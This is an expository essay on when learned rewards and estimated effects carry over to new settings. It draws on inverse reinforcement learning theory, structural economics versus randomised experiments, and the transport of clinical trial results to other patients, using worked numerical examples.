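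One such case is an environment that slows down so that every action has no effect half the time, while the discount factor rises from 0.9 to about 0.947 to compensate. Then $I - \tilde\gamma \tilde P_a$ is the same multiple of $I - \gamma P_a$ for every action, so the choice of action does not change. Another case is an environment where actions never influence the next state, before or after the change. Both sides of the condition are then the identity matrix.

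Two environments identify the reward when the joined matrix $[M_1\;M_2]$ from the previous section has rank $2|S|-1$. A prediction from one environment to the other is safe without further assumptions only when the rank is $|S|$, because the two environments then leave exactly the same ambiguity in the reward. An engineer choosing where to watch an expert wants an environment that would reveal a lot more about the reward, but an unrestricted reward learned in the source can't be trusted in such an environment.

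### When restrictions on the reward help

Most applied work in economics restricts the reward. Kalouptsidi and colleagues study a common form of this restriction, in which the state has two parts. The agent's actions control one part, such as whether a firm is already operating, while the other part, such as demand, evolves independently. The reward is an unknown amount that depends on the action and the controlled part, plus a coefficient times a return the researcher can measure.

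If returns vary enough, the data identify the coefficient. The unknown amounts remain ambiguous, but the remaining potential depends only on the controlled part of the state. Changing how demand evolves does not affect the shaping terms, so they still cancel. In the simulation, when high, medium and low demand are equally likely every period, the entry probability is 87.0% under all three sets of rewards. If a taxi driver's earnings fit this form, we could predict how the driver would respond to a change in how demand for rides fluctuates, but not to a change in how long it takes to drive back to the centre.

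This is why many economists' predictions about changed dynamics are sounder than the general result suggests. It also means that those predictions are only as sound as the assumption about the reward's form, which behaviour in one environment may not test.

*Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2026) shows that enough weaker restrictions, such as that a farmer's payoff from a crop rises with its profitability, can identify both the rewards and the discount factor without fixing any action's reward in advance. For farmers in Story County, Iowa, who plant corn after corn about 40% of the time, this assumption about profitability implies a discount factor between 0.681 and 0.848. Most studies assume a value between 0.9 and 0.99. A wrong discount factor changes every $A_a$, so even the predictions described above as safe depend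 on using the correct one.

Where a prediction is still not identified, researchers can report the full set of possible answers, as Kline and Tamer (2024) do in *Counterfactual Analysis in Empirical Games*.

### Farmland and fertiliser

Kalouptsidi and colleagues also compare two models of American farmers, using satellite-based records of land use from hundreds of counties between 2008 and 2013. Each year, a landowner either plants crops or does something else with the field, such as leaving it fallow or using it as pasture. The payoff depends on crop returns and on how long the field has been out of crops.

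One model sets the unknown part of the payoff from not planting to zero, as earlier work did. The other instead uses land sales, assuming that the price of a field equals its value to the owner. Sale prices provide evidence about the level of payoffs, which planting decisions alone cannot. A statistical test rejected the assumption that the unknown part is zero.

Both models predict that a lasting 10% rise in crop returns would increase cropland by about 5.7%, a long-run elasticity of 0.57. The predictions are identical because the change affects only the part of the payoff that the data identify.

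The two models disagree about how a fertiliser tax would affect cropland. Leaving a field fallow for a year lets the soil recover and saves fertiliser later. Kalouptsidi and colleagues had no direct measure of this saving, so they represented the tax by raising the cost of replanting by a tenth of each model's estimated benefit from a fallow year. The zero-payoff model predicts that cropland would rise by 32%, and the land-price model that it would fall by 16%.

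The average cost estimates show why the signs differ. In the land-price model, planting costs \$1,229 an acre if the field had crops the year before and \$1,119 after a year out of crops. The fallow year saves \$110, so the tax is about \$11 an acre. In the zero-payoff model, the corresponding costs are \$722 and \$2,584. The fallow year appears to do harm, and the "tax" becomes a subsidy of about \$186. (The article's printed formula has the opposite sign, but its description and results match this version.)

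The estimates are imprecise. For instance, the 95% interval for the \$1,119 runs from \$284 to \$4,020. The example doesn't show that responses to fertiliser taxes are unpredictable in general. If someone measured how much fertiliser a fallow year saves, the tax would be a known number of dollars per acre, and the two models would agree about its effect. The problem is using an unidentified part of the reward to determine the size of the change.

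### Behaviour and welfare

Predicting what an agent will do is easier than predicting how much better or worse off it will be. For example, doubling every reward has an identified effect on the simulated firm's behaviour but not on its value. Shaping lowers each state's value by that state's potential, and doubling the rewards doubles this reduction. The predicted gain for a firm that is already operating is therefore 120 higher when the fixed cost is set to zero than when the scrap value is set to zero, even though the two models predict identical behaviour.

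For the change in welfare to be identified, it is enough that the condition on behaviour holds and that

$$H_J = (I-\gamma\tilde P_J)(I-\gamma P_J)^{-1}$$

Known additive changes satisfy both, so all three versions of the firm gain the same amount from the subsidy of 0.9.

Transfer regret avoids the welfare problem because it compares policies within one environment. Someone deciding which of two cities to serve has to compare values across environments. A reward that produces the right driving in both cities could still rank the cities wrongly.

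### Reward and target values estimated together

Choosing one reward from the many that fit is called normalisation. Hao and colleagues do this with an anchor, which fixes the average reward in each state under some chosen policy. Economists often use a special case, setting one action's reward to zero everywhere. Another special case makes the rewards of all actions in each state add up to zero.

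Once the anchor is in place, the obvious method has two steps: estimate the reward in the source, then plan with it in the target. Hao and colleagues show how the first step can contaminate the second. With action $a_0$ as the anchor and its reward set to $g(s)$, they fit a function $q$ that should satisfy

$$q(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) - g(s) + \gamma_1 \sum_{s'} P_1(s' \mid s,a)\, q(s',a_0)$$

where $\pi$ is the expert's policy and the subscript 1 refers to the source. (This leaves out a constant that does not affect the reward.) The reward is then $r(s,a) = q(s,a) - q(s,a_0) + g(s)$. If the fitted $q$ is wrong by $e(s,a)$, the reward is wrong by $e(s,a) - e(s,a_0)$, and the two-step method plans as though this error were part of the expert's objective.

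But a wrong $q$ also fails to satisfy its own equation, and we can recover its error $e$ from the difference between the two sides. That difference is $-(I-\gamma_1 P_1^{a_0})e$, where $P_1^{a_0}$ is a source transition followed by action $a_0$. Multiplying it by the inverse of the matrix in brackets gives $-e$, the term needed to cancel the error in the target.

The coupled estimator makes this correction automatically by solving the source and target equations together. This minimax method searches for values that satisfy both sets of equations, while a second set of variables gives more weight to the equations those values don't satisfy. To a first approximation, errors from solving the source equation imperfectly no longer affect the target. Errors from estimating the transition probabilities remain in both methods, and Hao and colleagues don't claim that coupling is better in every finite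 sample.

The methods were tested on the sepsis simulator, which has 128 patient states and 8 treatment combinations. The learner had 2,500 source episodes and 25,000 target episodes. The table gives results for three levels of randomness in the target policy.

| | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error in state values, two-step | 83.4 | 72.8 | 22.6 |
| Squared error in state values, coupled | 6.7 | 6.3 | 2.9 |
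| Regret, two-step | 0.171 | 0.0595 | 0.0554 |
| Regret, coupled | 0.168 | 0.0570 | 0.0546 |

Coupling made the estimated values far more accurate but reduced regret by only 1% to 4%. A policy depends on how actions compare within each state, so even a large error doesn't change the policy if all the actions in a state share it. At the lowest level of randomness, differences between the learned and best policies contributed only about 0.016 to the squared value error under either method. The coupled estimator is therefore more useful for predicting how well patients will do than for choosing their treatments.

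It is also unclear how much of the gain would remain if the two-step method were fitted better. The two methods agree to a first approximation if the first step satisfies its equation exactly. In this simulator, the equation is a linear system with 1,024 unknowns, which a computer could solve directly wherever the data cover the relevant states and actions. The case for coupling is stronger in larger problems, where the equation cannot be solved exactly, but Hao and colleagues have not yet tested coupling on them.

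### Does the target policy depend on the anchor?

Both methods estimate the same target policy, which depends on the anchor. Changing the anchor action's reward by $d$ changes the reward of every other action $a$ by $A_a d$. These changes don't affect the source policy, but they leave the target policy unchanged for every $d$ only if $\tilde A_a = A_a$, the same strict condition as before. If the condition fails, neither more data nor a better estimator can remove the dependence on the anchor.

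A medical example shows what can go wrong. A patient is either ill or well. Each period of illness gives a reward of −1, and each treatment subtracts a further 2. In the source environment, treatment cures an ill patient half the time, untreated patients stay ill, and well patients stay well. With a discount factor of 0.9, always treating an ill patient has a value of −5.5 and never treating has a value of −10, so a good doctor treats.

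Suppose an engineer uses "no treatment" as the anchor and sets its reward to zero in both states, which assumes that untreated illness carries no penalty. The doctor's behaviour then makes sense only if treating an ill patient is rewarding in itself. The reward that fits is +2.5 per treatment, and it reproduces the doctor's behaviour in the source perfectly.

In the target environment, the infection is resistant and treatment never works. A doctor would stop treating, which is the right choice whenever the chance of a cure is below about 22%. The planner with the zero anchor treats the patient forever because its expected reward is 2.5 each time, and its regret is 20. If the engineer had set the anchor to −1 for an ill patient and 0 for a well one, the learned reward would have been correct and the planner would have stopped.

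The sepsis experiment could not have revealed such a failure, because Hao and colleagues took the anchor from the simulator's own expected reward for no treatment and measured regret against the resulting anchored reward. They say that they study what happens after someone has chosen a normalisation, and do not try to resolve the ambiguity. Their source and target also had different discount factors, 0.95 and 0.975, so the choice of anchor could matter even if patients responded identically in both.

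Outside a simulator, the anchor has to come from evidence. Hao and colleagues suggest using historical outcomes under standard care. If a hospital records how patients in each state fared, and those outcomes measure the same thing as the reward, their averages give the anchor for the policy the hospital was following. In the example, records of untreated patients would show that illness is harmful, which could not be inferred from the doctor's choices alone.

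## The economists' dispute over theory, experiments and transfer

Economists have long disagreed about how to find relations that still hold after a policy changes. In 1944 Trygve Haavelmo, a Norwegian econometrician, illustrated the problem with a car. Speed tests on a flat, dry road would show accurately how the car's top speed depends on how far the driver presses the accelerator. That relation is good enough for driving on the same road, but it could fail on a hill or after a change to the engine. The mechanical laws behind it would still hold. Haavelmo called a relation autonomous if it keeps holding when other parts of the system change. Autonomy is a matter of degree, and a close fit to the data is no evidence of it.

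### Preferences, behaviour and the Lucas critique

Jacob Marschak pointed out in 1953 that a decision rarely requires knowledge of every autonomous relation. If a government has changed its fuel tax many times, its records show how sales respond, and it can predict the effect of another such change without knowing anything about drivers' preferences. If it has never taxed fuel, it has to infer the response from something else, such as how sales reacted to the price of oil. James Heckman later gave the name "Marschak's maxim" to the idea that one should learn only the combination of facts a decision requires. The engineer who predicted the response to a toll without knowing the driver's reward was following this maxim.

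In 1976 Robert Lucas criticised the forecasting models of the time for assuming that people would behave as they had before when policy changed. Suppose a household wants steady spending and can save or borrow at 5% interest. If it receives a one-off bonus of \$1,000, it will spend about \$48 more each year and save the rest. An economist who has seen only one-off bonuses concludes that households spend about 5 cents of each extra dollar in the year they get it. If the government then promises \$1,000 every year, the economist predicts \$48 of extra spending in the first year, but the household will spend the full \$1,000 because it expects a different income, even though its preferences are the same.

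The Lucas critique is therefore a reason to carry over preferences and work out the new behaviour from them, which is also the argument for transferring a reward instead of a policy. But it doesn't show how to learn the preferences. A household that simply enjoys having savings might also spend \$48 of a one-off bonus, but it would save much of a yearly one. The critique also doesn't show that preferences stay the same.

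### The case for modelling preferences

Structural economists estimate the preferences and constraints behind people's choices, then use them to predict choices under a new policy. Their best argument is that nobody can run a trial of every policy. Todd and Wolpin (2002), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, point out that a trial measures the effect of a programme as implemented, and that varying the programme enough to evaluate many alternatives is usually infeasible. Trials also tend to end after a few years, while the policy they are meant to inform may be permanent.

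Theory can sometimes close such a gap with modest assumptions. The economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright give a good example from health insurance (Deaton and Cartwright (2018), in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials*). The RAND health experiment lowered the price of medical care for some American families, but only for a limited time. Families who expect care to cost more later may bring treatment forward, so the trial could exaggerate the response to a permanent price cut. Let $s_{jk}$ be the change in care in period $j$ when the price in period $k$ rises by a dollar. (These responses leave out the effect of the price change on families' real income.) Period 1 is the trial and period 2 is the time after it. The response to a permanent change is then

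$$S = s_{11} + s_{12}$$

The trial gives $s_{11}$, but nobody varied the later price, so $s_{12}$ is missing. Kenneth Arrow noticed that records from after the trial give $s_{21}$, the effect of the trial price on later care, and that the standard theory of consumer choice implies $s_{12} = s_{21}$. Suppose a one-dollar price cut during the trial leads to 10 more visits then and 4 fewer afterwards. A permanent cut would lead to 6 more visits in the trial period, not 10. Arrow needed only one fact about preferences to get the answer, as Marschak's maxim recommends. (In the actual experiment, the short-run and long-run responses seem to have been similar.)

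Economists can also use structural models to judge whether a policy makes people better off, which people's response to the policy does not show by itself. The models allow this because they link behaviour to preferences. An engineer needs that link even more than an economist does, because a planner uses the preferences to choose actions.

### The case for experiments

Estimated preferences are only as credible as the assumptions behind them. Todd and Wolpin acknowledge that researchers often revise a model until it fits, which makes a good fit weak evidence. In the previous section, two models fitted a firm's behaviour equally well, but only one predicted that the firm would enter if entry became cheaper. Even John Rust, whose bus-engine model is a classic of the structural approach, warns in *The Limits of Inference with Theory* (2014) that theory "is not a panacea" and that there may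 be nothing truly structural for economists to find.

A randomised experiment avoids most of these assumptions. It gives an unbiased estimate of the average effect in the trial sample without any model of how people choose. In 1986 Robert LaLonde compared the result of a randomised trial of job training with the estimates that standard non-experimental methods would have given, and many of those estimates were far from the trial result. Heckman and Joseph Hotz replied that tests on data from before the training would have ruled out the bad models, but researchers don't always run such tests. Guido Imbens places randomised experiments "at the very top" of the hierarchy of evidence, a ranking that Deaton and Cartwright reject.

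Defenders of experiments reasonably propose to address the question of transfer by running more of them. Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo argued in 2009 that enough experiments in sufficiently varied places would show how an effect varies with local conditions, and that the same cannot be said of observational studies. A policymaker could then predict the effect in a new place from the effects in similar places, without a theory of preferences. This assumes that researchers did not choose the trial sites for reasons related to the size of the effect.

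### Knowing why a treatment worked

Deaton and Cartwright argue that seeing a result repeated is not enough to show that it will hold in new circumstances. They use Bertrand Russell's example of a chicken that learns over many mornings that the farmer's arrival means food, but on Christmas morning he wrings its neck. A randomised trial of the farmer's visits would have led the chicken to the same conclusion, because to predict the change it needed to know why the farmer was feeding it.

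A treatment usually works only in combination with other conditions, which Deaton and Cartwright call support factors. For example, a television left on can burn down a house only if there is also a wiring fault and something nearby to catch fire. In their notation, the effect on person $i$ is $\theta(w_i)$, where $w_i$ lists that person's support factors. The average effect can differ between two populations because the mix of $w$ differs or because $\theta$ itself does. If only the mix differs, researchers can correct for it by reweighting the trial results, provided they have recorded the right factors. Reweighting can't correct for a difference in $\theta$. Paying parents to take their children to a clinic, for instance, can't improve health where there is no working clinic, whatever the mix of families.

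Formal transport methods also require someone to state which mechanisms the two settings share. Deaton and Cartwright object that the main attraction of trials is that they don't depend on prior knowledge, and that this advantage is lost as soon as anyone uses the results elsewhere. They summarise the problem as "credibility in estimation can lead to incredibility in use". This is a fair criticism of assuming by default that a trial result will hold elsewhere, but it doesn't make an untested structural model any more credible.

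Ordinary knowledge of the support factors is sometimes enough to predict that an effect will transfer. Cash payments for school attendance work only if parents want the money and don't strongly oppose schooling, a school is within reach, and the government makes the payments. These conditions hold in many countries. Deaton and Cartwright cite 29 estimates of the effect on attendance, of which 25 were positive, but the 29 ranged from −8 to +38 percentage points. Knowing why the payments work makes it easier to predict the direction of the effect than its size.

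Another programme gave very poor families livestock, training and other support. It had largely positive, lasting effects in five of six countries, but not in Honduras, where the chickens died. A later trial in South India did not reproduce the benefits, because the control group had access to much the same help. Without knowing this, readers could easily have misread the result.

Learned rewards have support factors as well. Suppose raters prefer answers with references because the references in the source data are nearly always real. A reward model may learn to give higher scores to answers with references, whether or not the references are real, and its scores will then mislead in a setting where many are invented. More ratings from the source would not reveal the problem.

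### Forecasting a subsidy that nobody had received

Todd and Wolpin tested a structural model on PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that paid poor rural families when their children attended school. The government had randomly assigned 320 villages to the programme and 186 to a control group. Todd and Wolpin fitted their model only to families who had received no payments, then forecast what the payments would do.

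In the model, a couple decides each year whether to have another child, and whether each existing child attends school, works for pay or stays at home. Schools charged no fees, so the data contained no variation in the price of attendance. But a teenager in school gives up a wage, and wages differed between families and villages. A family with income $y$ has $y + w$ if the child works for a wage $w$, and $y + b$ if the child attends school and the family receives a subsidy $b$. For this choice, the subsidy is equivalent to raising the family's income by $b$ and cutting the child's wage by $b$. Todd and Wolpin could therefore estimate its effect from how families responded to income and wages.

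For children aged 12 to 15, the model forecast attendance of 74.9% among girls and 77.1% among boys. The actual figures were 74.4% and 76.3%. The match is impressive but partly luck, because the comparison involved only 223 girls, and chance alone could easily move their attendance rate by three percentage points.

Predicting the change in attendance is a harder test than predicting its level, since most of these children would have gone to school anyway. For girls, the model predicted a rise of about 10 points, and the trial measured a rise of between 7.9 and 10.3, depending on the method. For boys, the model predicted a similar rise, but the measured effects were smaller and mostly indistinguishable from zero. The model tended to underestimate attendance without the subsidy by a few points, so for boys the two errors partly cancelled in the forecast of attendance with the subsidy. Among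 children who had finished primary school but were behind for their age, the forecast was too high by 7.2 points for girls and 8.4 for boys.

Todd and Wolpin then used the model to evaluate policies that nobody had tried. It predicted that the original subsidy, if available throughout a family's life, would add about 0.54 years of schooling per child. Dropping payments for the early grades, which nearly all children complete anyway, would lose about 30% of that gain, because money for younger children helps a family keep older ones in school. Spending the savings on larger payments in later grades would instead raise the gain by about a quarter, at no extra cost. A trial of the original programme could not have produced these predictions, and it doesn't confirm them.

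This is encouraging evidence that a model of preferences can predict responses to a new policy, but the case was favourable to transfer. The subsidy was a known additive change to payoffs, and the effect of such a change on behaviour can be identified even when the reward is not. Wages also showed how much a peso mattered to families, and random assignment ensured that the treated families came from the same population as the controls. Because no family in their data had received a subsidy, Todd and Wolpin also had to assume that parents value a peso from the government the same as a peso from a child's work. Orazio Attanasio, Costas Meghir and Ana Santiago used data from after the programme began, so their model could let the two values differ.

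An engineer could run a similar test by fitting a reward in some environments and predicting the expert's behaviour in a held-out one. Galiani and Pantano, in *Structural Models*, recommend reserving some experimental variation for validation whenever possible. But such a test measures how well the model predicts people's choices, not the regret of a planner that chooses actions for them.

### Early sites and later ones

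*Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) is a demanding test of the case for repeated experiments. The company Opower mailed households reports that compared their electricity use with their neighbours' and suggested ways to save. It ran 111 randomised trials of the reports, covering 8.6 million households across the United States. Allcott used detailed data on 508,000 households at the first ten sites to predict the average saving at the next 101.

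The reports cut electricity use by about 1.7% at the first ten sites and by 1.26% at the later ones. Adjusting for differences between households did not help. Reweighting the early households to resemble the later ones still gave a prediction 0.41 percentage points too high, and assuming that savings vary linearly with household characteristics gave one 0.66 points too high. Homes with electric heating had saved more at the early sites, and their share of homes was 12% there but 36% at the later sites, so the linear method raised its prediction when it should have lowered it. Across a nationwide programme, the two errors would overstate first-year savings by \$560 million to \$920 million. The predictions for individual sites were also uncorrelated with the actual results.

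The early sites were unusual in ways that the household data didn't capture. Utilities in environmentalist areas adopted the reports sooner, and their customers responded more. Many utilities also began with their heaviest users, who had more to save. The ten replications were therefore not a random sample of the places that might use the programme.

Allcott found that predicting a site's effect from trials elsewhere was still more accurate than estimating it at the site without randomisation, and so does not conclude that economists should give up trials. The result supports the defenders of experiments on how to measure an effect, and Deaton and Cartwright on what is needed to apply the measurement elsewhere.

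Developers who train reward models probably have the same selection problem. They often begin with willing users, or with customers for whom the product already works well, and adding more sources like these would not make the data representative. The analogy is imperfect because Allcott measured an average effect, which can fall at later sites just because the mix of households is different. A change in the mix of cases would not harm a reward model that scores each kind of case correctly.

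*How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?* (Vivalt, 2020) compares a wider range of development programmes, using 635 papers on 20 types of intervention. It finds that effects vary widely and are smaller when governments run the programme than when academics or charities do, even after controlling for sample size. According to Collins, in *Generalisability*, using one study to predict the sign of the effect in a similar study gives the right answer 61% of the time, not much better than a coin toss. Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Eva Vivalt's research suggests social science findings don't generalize*, report that a typical result differs from the average of earlier similar studies by almost 100%.

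Some of this variation is sampling error, and a wrong sign matters little when both effects are close to zero. Vivalt therefore recommends measuring the variation with $\tau^2$, the variance of the true effects across studies, which excludes sampling error. If the true effects follow a bell curve with an average of 0.1 and $\tau$ is also 0.1, the programme will do harm in about one in six new settings, however precisely researchers have measured the average. Accounting for study characteristics appreciably reduced the unexplained variation, which gives some support for investigating why results differ.

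These figures probably overstate the problem for a learned reward. Two cash-transfer programmes may differ in size, rules and staff, so part of the variation in results comes from grouping different treatments under one name. A reward model is the same function wherever developers use it, and only the people, the inputs and what the planner does with the scores can change.

### New people or new choices

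Liang (2025) notes in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* that machine learning now predicts several kinds of economic behaviour, including bargaining and choice under uncertainty, better than classic economic models do. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) directly tests whether machine learning also transfers better. Of the four main studies, this one is the closest to learning a reward from human judgements.

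Andrews and colleagues used data from 44 groups of people, who stated the guaranteed amount of money they considered as good as a given lottery with two possible prizes. The economic models included expected utility, which has a single parameter for attitude to risk, and cumulative prospect theory, which has four parameters and also accounts for people misjudging probabilities. The researchers compared these models with two flexible algorithms, including a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

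Within a group, both flexible algorithms predicted better than both economic models in 38 of 44 cases, though the margin was small. Prospect theory's average error was 1.06 times the random forest's. Andrews and colleagues then fitted each method to one group and tested it on another. They divided its error by the lowest error that any method could achieve when fitted to the test group.

| Method | 5th percentile of relative error | 95th percentile of relative error |
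|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory | 1.02 | 2.62 |
| Random forest | 1.02 | 6.42 |

The random forest's smallest transfer errors were as small as prospect theory's, but its largest were much larger. Andrews and colleagues found that this difference can't be explained only by a flexible method learning quirks of the group it was fitted to. In 30 of the samples, from different countries, people had judged almost exactly the same lotteries, and the ranges of transfer error among these samples were nearly identical for all the methods. The economic models had an advantage mainly when the target sample contained different lotteries.

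A small example shows why. Suppose people value an even chance of \$10 or nothing at \$3. A decision tree that has seen only this lottery predicts \$3 for every lottery. Expected utility uses the same answer to estimate how much people dislike risk. Now offer them a 10% chance of \$20 and otherwise \$10, which they value at \$11. Expected utility predicts \$10.87, while the tree still predicts \$3, although \$10 is the least anyone could win. (Andrews and colleagues give about \$10.80, but the risk parameter they print does not reproduce the original \$3.)

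The full data show the same pattern. In three groups, only the probabilities varied, not the prizes. When one of these groups was the source, a simple rule predicted that the random forest's error would be 5.47 times that of prospect theory, compared with 1.43 times for the other sources. The gap between the two models was also smaller with three source groups instead of one.

The result suggests treating a learned reward's transfer to new judges separately from its transfer to new kinds of item. If a reward model is used in another country but scores the same kinds of response, a theory of preferences may offer little advantage, since models with and without one will both reflect the original judges' tastes. If it has to score new kinds of response, a correct theory could help a great deal. Most reward models for language are flexible neural networks, which in this respect resemble the random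 forest more than prospect theory.

The comparison has limits. Three numbers describe a lottery completely, and economists have a good idea of how people combine them, but there is no comparable theory of what makes an essay or a piece of advice good. Andrews and colleagues also mainly assume that the target is a random draw from the same collection of groups as the sources, which someone who deploys a model in an unusual setting can't rely on. They do show that prospect theory keeps its advantage in the worst cases when they relax this assumption.

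Theory and flexible learning can also be combined. *Teaching Economics to the Machines* describes a method that trains a neural network first on artificial data from an economic model and then on real data, so the network starts from the theory but can depart from it. In predicting option prices, this method substantially outperformed both the economic model and a network trained on real data alone. A reward model could start from a theory of choice in the same way, but only for decisions where a good theory exists. Real data from the source would then correct the theory's mistakes only for the kinds of cases found in the source.

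## Carrying clinical trial results to other patients

Doctors mostly treat patients who took no part in the trials they rely on. They give the same treatment to different people, much as a developer might use a reward model to score familiar kinds of response for unfamiliar users. Epidemiologists have worked out when a trial result still applies.

Researchers call the problem generalisability if the trial participants came from the target population, such as when the target is all Americans with HIV and the volunteers are drawn from that group. They call it transportability if the target is a separate population, such as patients in another country. *Improving trial generalizability using observational studies* (2020) notes that in a transport problem, researchers can't adjust for a variable that completely separates the two groups. If every participant is American and every target patient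 is French, the trial has no French patients to weight more heavily. Researchers then have to assume that nationality makes no difference once they have adjusted for everything else. Applying a reward learned on the test track to the city is a transport problem of this kind.

### Three conditions

Trial participants have $S=1$ and target patients have $S=0$, $X$ denotes traits measured before treatment, and $Y^a$ denotes the outcome a person would have under treatment $a$. *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues, 2018) gives conditions that, together with proper randomisation, justify applying the trial's results to the target patients.

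Exchangeability means that participants and target patients with the same measured traits would have the same average outcome under each treatment:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y^a \mid X=x, S=1] = \mathbb{E}[Y^a \mid X=x, S=0]$$

Researchers who want only the average difference between two treatments can assume less. They need that difference to be the same for trial participants and other patients at each value of $X$, so $X$ has to include the traits that change the treatment's effect, but not everything that affects the outcome.

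Positivity means that every combination of traits found in the target had some chance of appearing in the trial:

$$\Pr(S=1 \mid X=x) > 0 \quad \text{for every } x \text{ that occurs in the target}$$

The treatment must also be the same in the trial and in the target population. A participant who received treatment $a$ has the outcome $Y = Y^a$, and $a$ must mean the same thing for a target patient. Li, Buchanan and Cole (2021), in *Generalizing trial evidence to target populations in non-nested designs*, give the example of a trial that offers counselling on taking the drugs regularly, which patients outside the trial don't get. They also assume that one person's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome, which is doubtful for vaccines, because vaccinated people protect their neighbours.

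Taking part in a trial can itself improve patients' results. *Does HAART Efficacy Translate to Effectiveness?* reports such an effect on HIV suppression at one American clinic in the early years of combination therapy, though a third of the patients had no outcome measurement. *Selection on treatment in the target population of generalizabillity and transportability analyses* (2022) considers the effect of giving the target population the trial's procedures as well as the drug. This is the right effect to estimate only for a health service that plans to provide both.

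As Li and colleagues explain, researchers can check positivity by plotting the estimated chances of participation, but they can't test exchangeability without outcomes from the target. They can still calculate how much a violation would matter. *Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population* deals with a trait that the trial recorded but is missing from the target data. In the Los Angeles example, the treatment raised the chance of recovery by 0.10 for the young and 0.30 for the old. If between 40% and 70% of target patients are old, the average effect is between 0.18 and 0.24.

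### Standardisation and inverse-odds weighting

Standardisation fits a model of outcomes to the trial, predicts how each target patient would fare with and without the treatment, and averages the differences:

$$\Delta^* = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X, A=1, S=1] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X, A=0, S=1] \,\big|\, S=0\,\big]$$

Here $A$ is the treatment a participant received. This extends the age formula for New York to any number of traits.

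Inverse-odds weighting makes the trial resemble the target instead. Researchers pool the two groups, estimate the chance that a person with traits $x$ is a trial participant, and give each participant the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{\Pr(S=0 \mid X=x)}{\Pr(S=1 \mid X=x)}$$

Suppose a trial has 700 young and 300 old participants, while a sample of 1,000 target patients has 400 young and 600 old. Each young participant gets a weight of 400/700, or about 0.57, and each old one gets 600/300, or 2. After weighting, the trial is 60% old, like the target sample. Both methods give an average effect of 0.22, the same as the age formula gave for New York.

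Weighting makes the estimate less precise, and researchers often measure this loss by the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$. Here it is 700, so the weighted trial is about as informative as an unweighted one with 700 participants. If the trial had instead had 990 young participants and only 10 old ones, each old participant would have a weight of 60, and the effective sample size would fall to 28. With five old participants in each arm, one more recovery among the five treated would raise the estimated effect by 12 percentage points.

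A common remedy is to trim extreme weights. *Estimating the impact of stimulant use on initiation of buprenorphine* describes trimming at the 1st and 99th percentiles, which reduces noise but introduces bias. In the example, the ten old participants have the top 1% of weights, so trimming would cut their share of the weighted sample from 60% to a few per cent. The estimate would be much steadier, but it would mostly reflect the young participants.

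Thin overlap is harder to notice with standardisation, because a model fitted almost entirely to young people will still produce predictions for old people. Li and colleagues also study "doubly robust" estimators, which combine a model of outcomes with a model of participation and need only one of the two to be correct. But these estimators can't make up for missing patients. If old people had no chance of entering the trial, researchers would have to make further assumptions or restrict the target population, as *Bayesian Propensity Score Predictive Inference for Extending Trial Findings to Target Populations* (2026) notes.

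### Reweighting an HIV trial

ACTG 320 was a 1996 American trial that added a third drug, indinavir, to a two-drug treatment for HIV. According to Treatment Action Group's *It's Time to Change the Standard of Care for People with AIDS*, 63 of the 579 patients on two drugs developed AIDS or died, compared with 33 of the 577 on three.

In 2010 Stephen Cole and Elizabeth Stuart asked what the trial's treatment effect would have been among people infected with HIV in the United States in 2006. They weighted each participant by the inverse of that person's probability of selection into the trial, estimated from age, sex and race. This method is closely related to inverse-odds weighting.

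| | Hazard ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trial as conducted | 0.51 | 0.33 to 0.77 |
| Weighted to the target | 0.57 | 0.33 to 1.00 |

The hazard ratio compares the rates at which patients in the two groups develop AIDS or die, so 0.51 means the third drug roughly halved the rate. Weighting made the estimated benefit a little smaller and much less certain, and the interval now reaches 1, which would mean no effect.

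Cole and Stuart said that their result depends on having measured the traits that affect both selection and the size of the effect. That assumption is hard to meet here. NATAP, an HIV information organisation, describes the trial as designed for people with fewer than 200 CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. The participants averaged 86, whereas recently infected people usually have several hundred. Weighting by age, sex and race can't correct for that difference, because the trial was not designed to include people with healthier immune systems. The reweighted figure is best read as showing only how much the participants' age, sex and race affected the result.

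### Checking a transported effect

Virkud, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2025), in *Clarifying contradictions*, compared transported estimates with results from the target, using two trials of the same hormone injection for women who had already had a preterm birth. In the Meis trial, with 463 American women, the injection reduced the risk of another preterm birth from 54.9% to 36.3%. The PROLONG trial followed the same protocol with 1,708 women in nine countries. It found a risk of 21.9% with placebo and 23.1% with the injection.

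If measured differences between the women explained why the two trials had conflicting results, transporting each trial's result to the other's population should reproduce the result found there. Virkud and colleagues tested this using ten traits, including the number of earlier preterm births, race and smoking. The table gives the change in risk in percentage points, with 95% intervals. The observed effects are adjusted for differences between the treatment groups.

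| Target population | Observed effect | Effect transported from the other trial |
|---|---|---|
| PROLONG | 1.0 (−3.1 to 4.8) | −18.6 (−55.9 to 8.8) |
| Meis | −17.5 (−27.2 to −7.8) | 5.2 (−17.3 to 18.1) |

Neither transported estimate came close to the observed effect, but the intervals are so wide that chance could account for the mismatch in either direction. The populations were also very different. For example, 88% of the women in PROLONG were white, but Meis included only 113 white women from whom to estimate the effect in that group.

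Virkud and colleagues suspect that unmeasured traits or circumstances, such as access to good care, changed the effect. They also say the Meis result may have been partly luck. In that trial, 41% of the placebo group had already had more than one preterm birth, compared with 28% of the treated group. Adjusting for this made little difference, but unmeasured risk factors may have been unbalanced too. If they made the trial's estimate wrong, no method of transporting it to other patients could correct the error.

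### The choice of scale

Suppose a drug cuts the risk of a heart attack from 10% to 5%, and a doctor wants to know what it would do for patients whose risk is 40%. The answer depends on which measure of the effect stays the same.

| Measure assumed to stay the same | Value in the trial | Predicted risk with the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | −5 points | 35% |
| Risk ratio | 0.50 | 20% |
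| Odds ratio | 0.47 | 24% |
| Survival ratio (chance of avoiding the event) | 1.06 | 37% |

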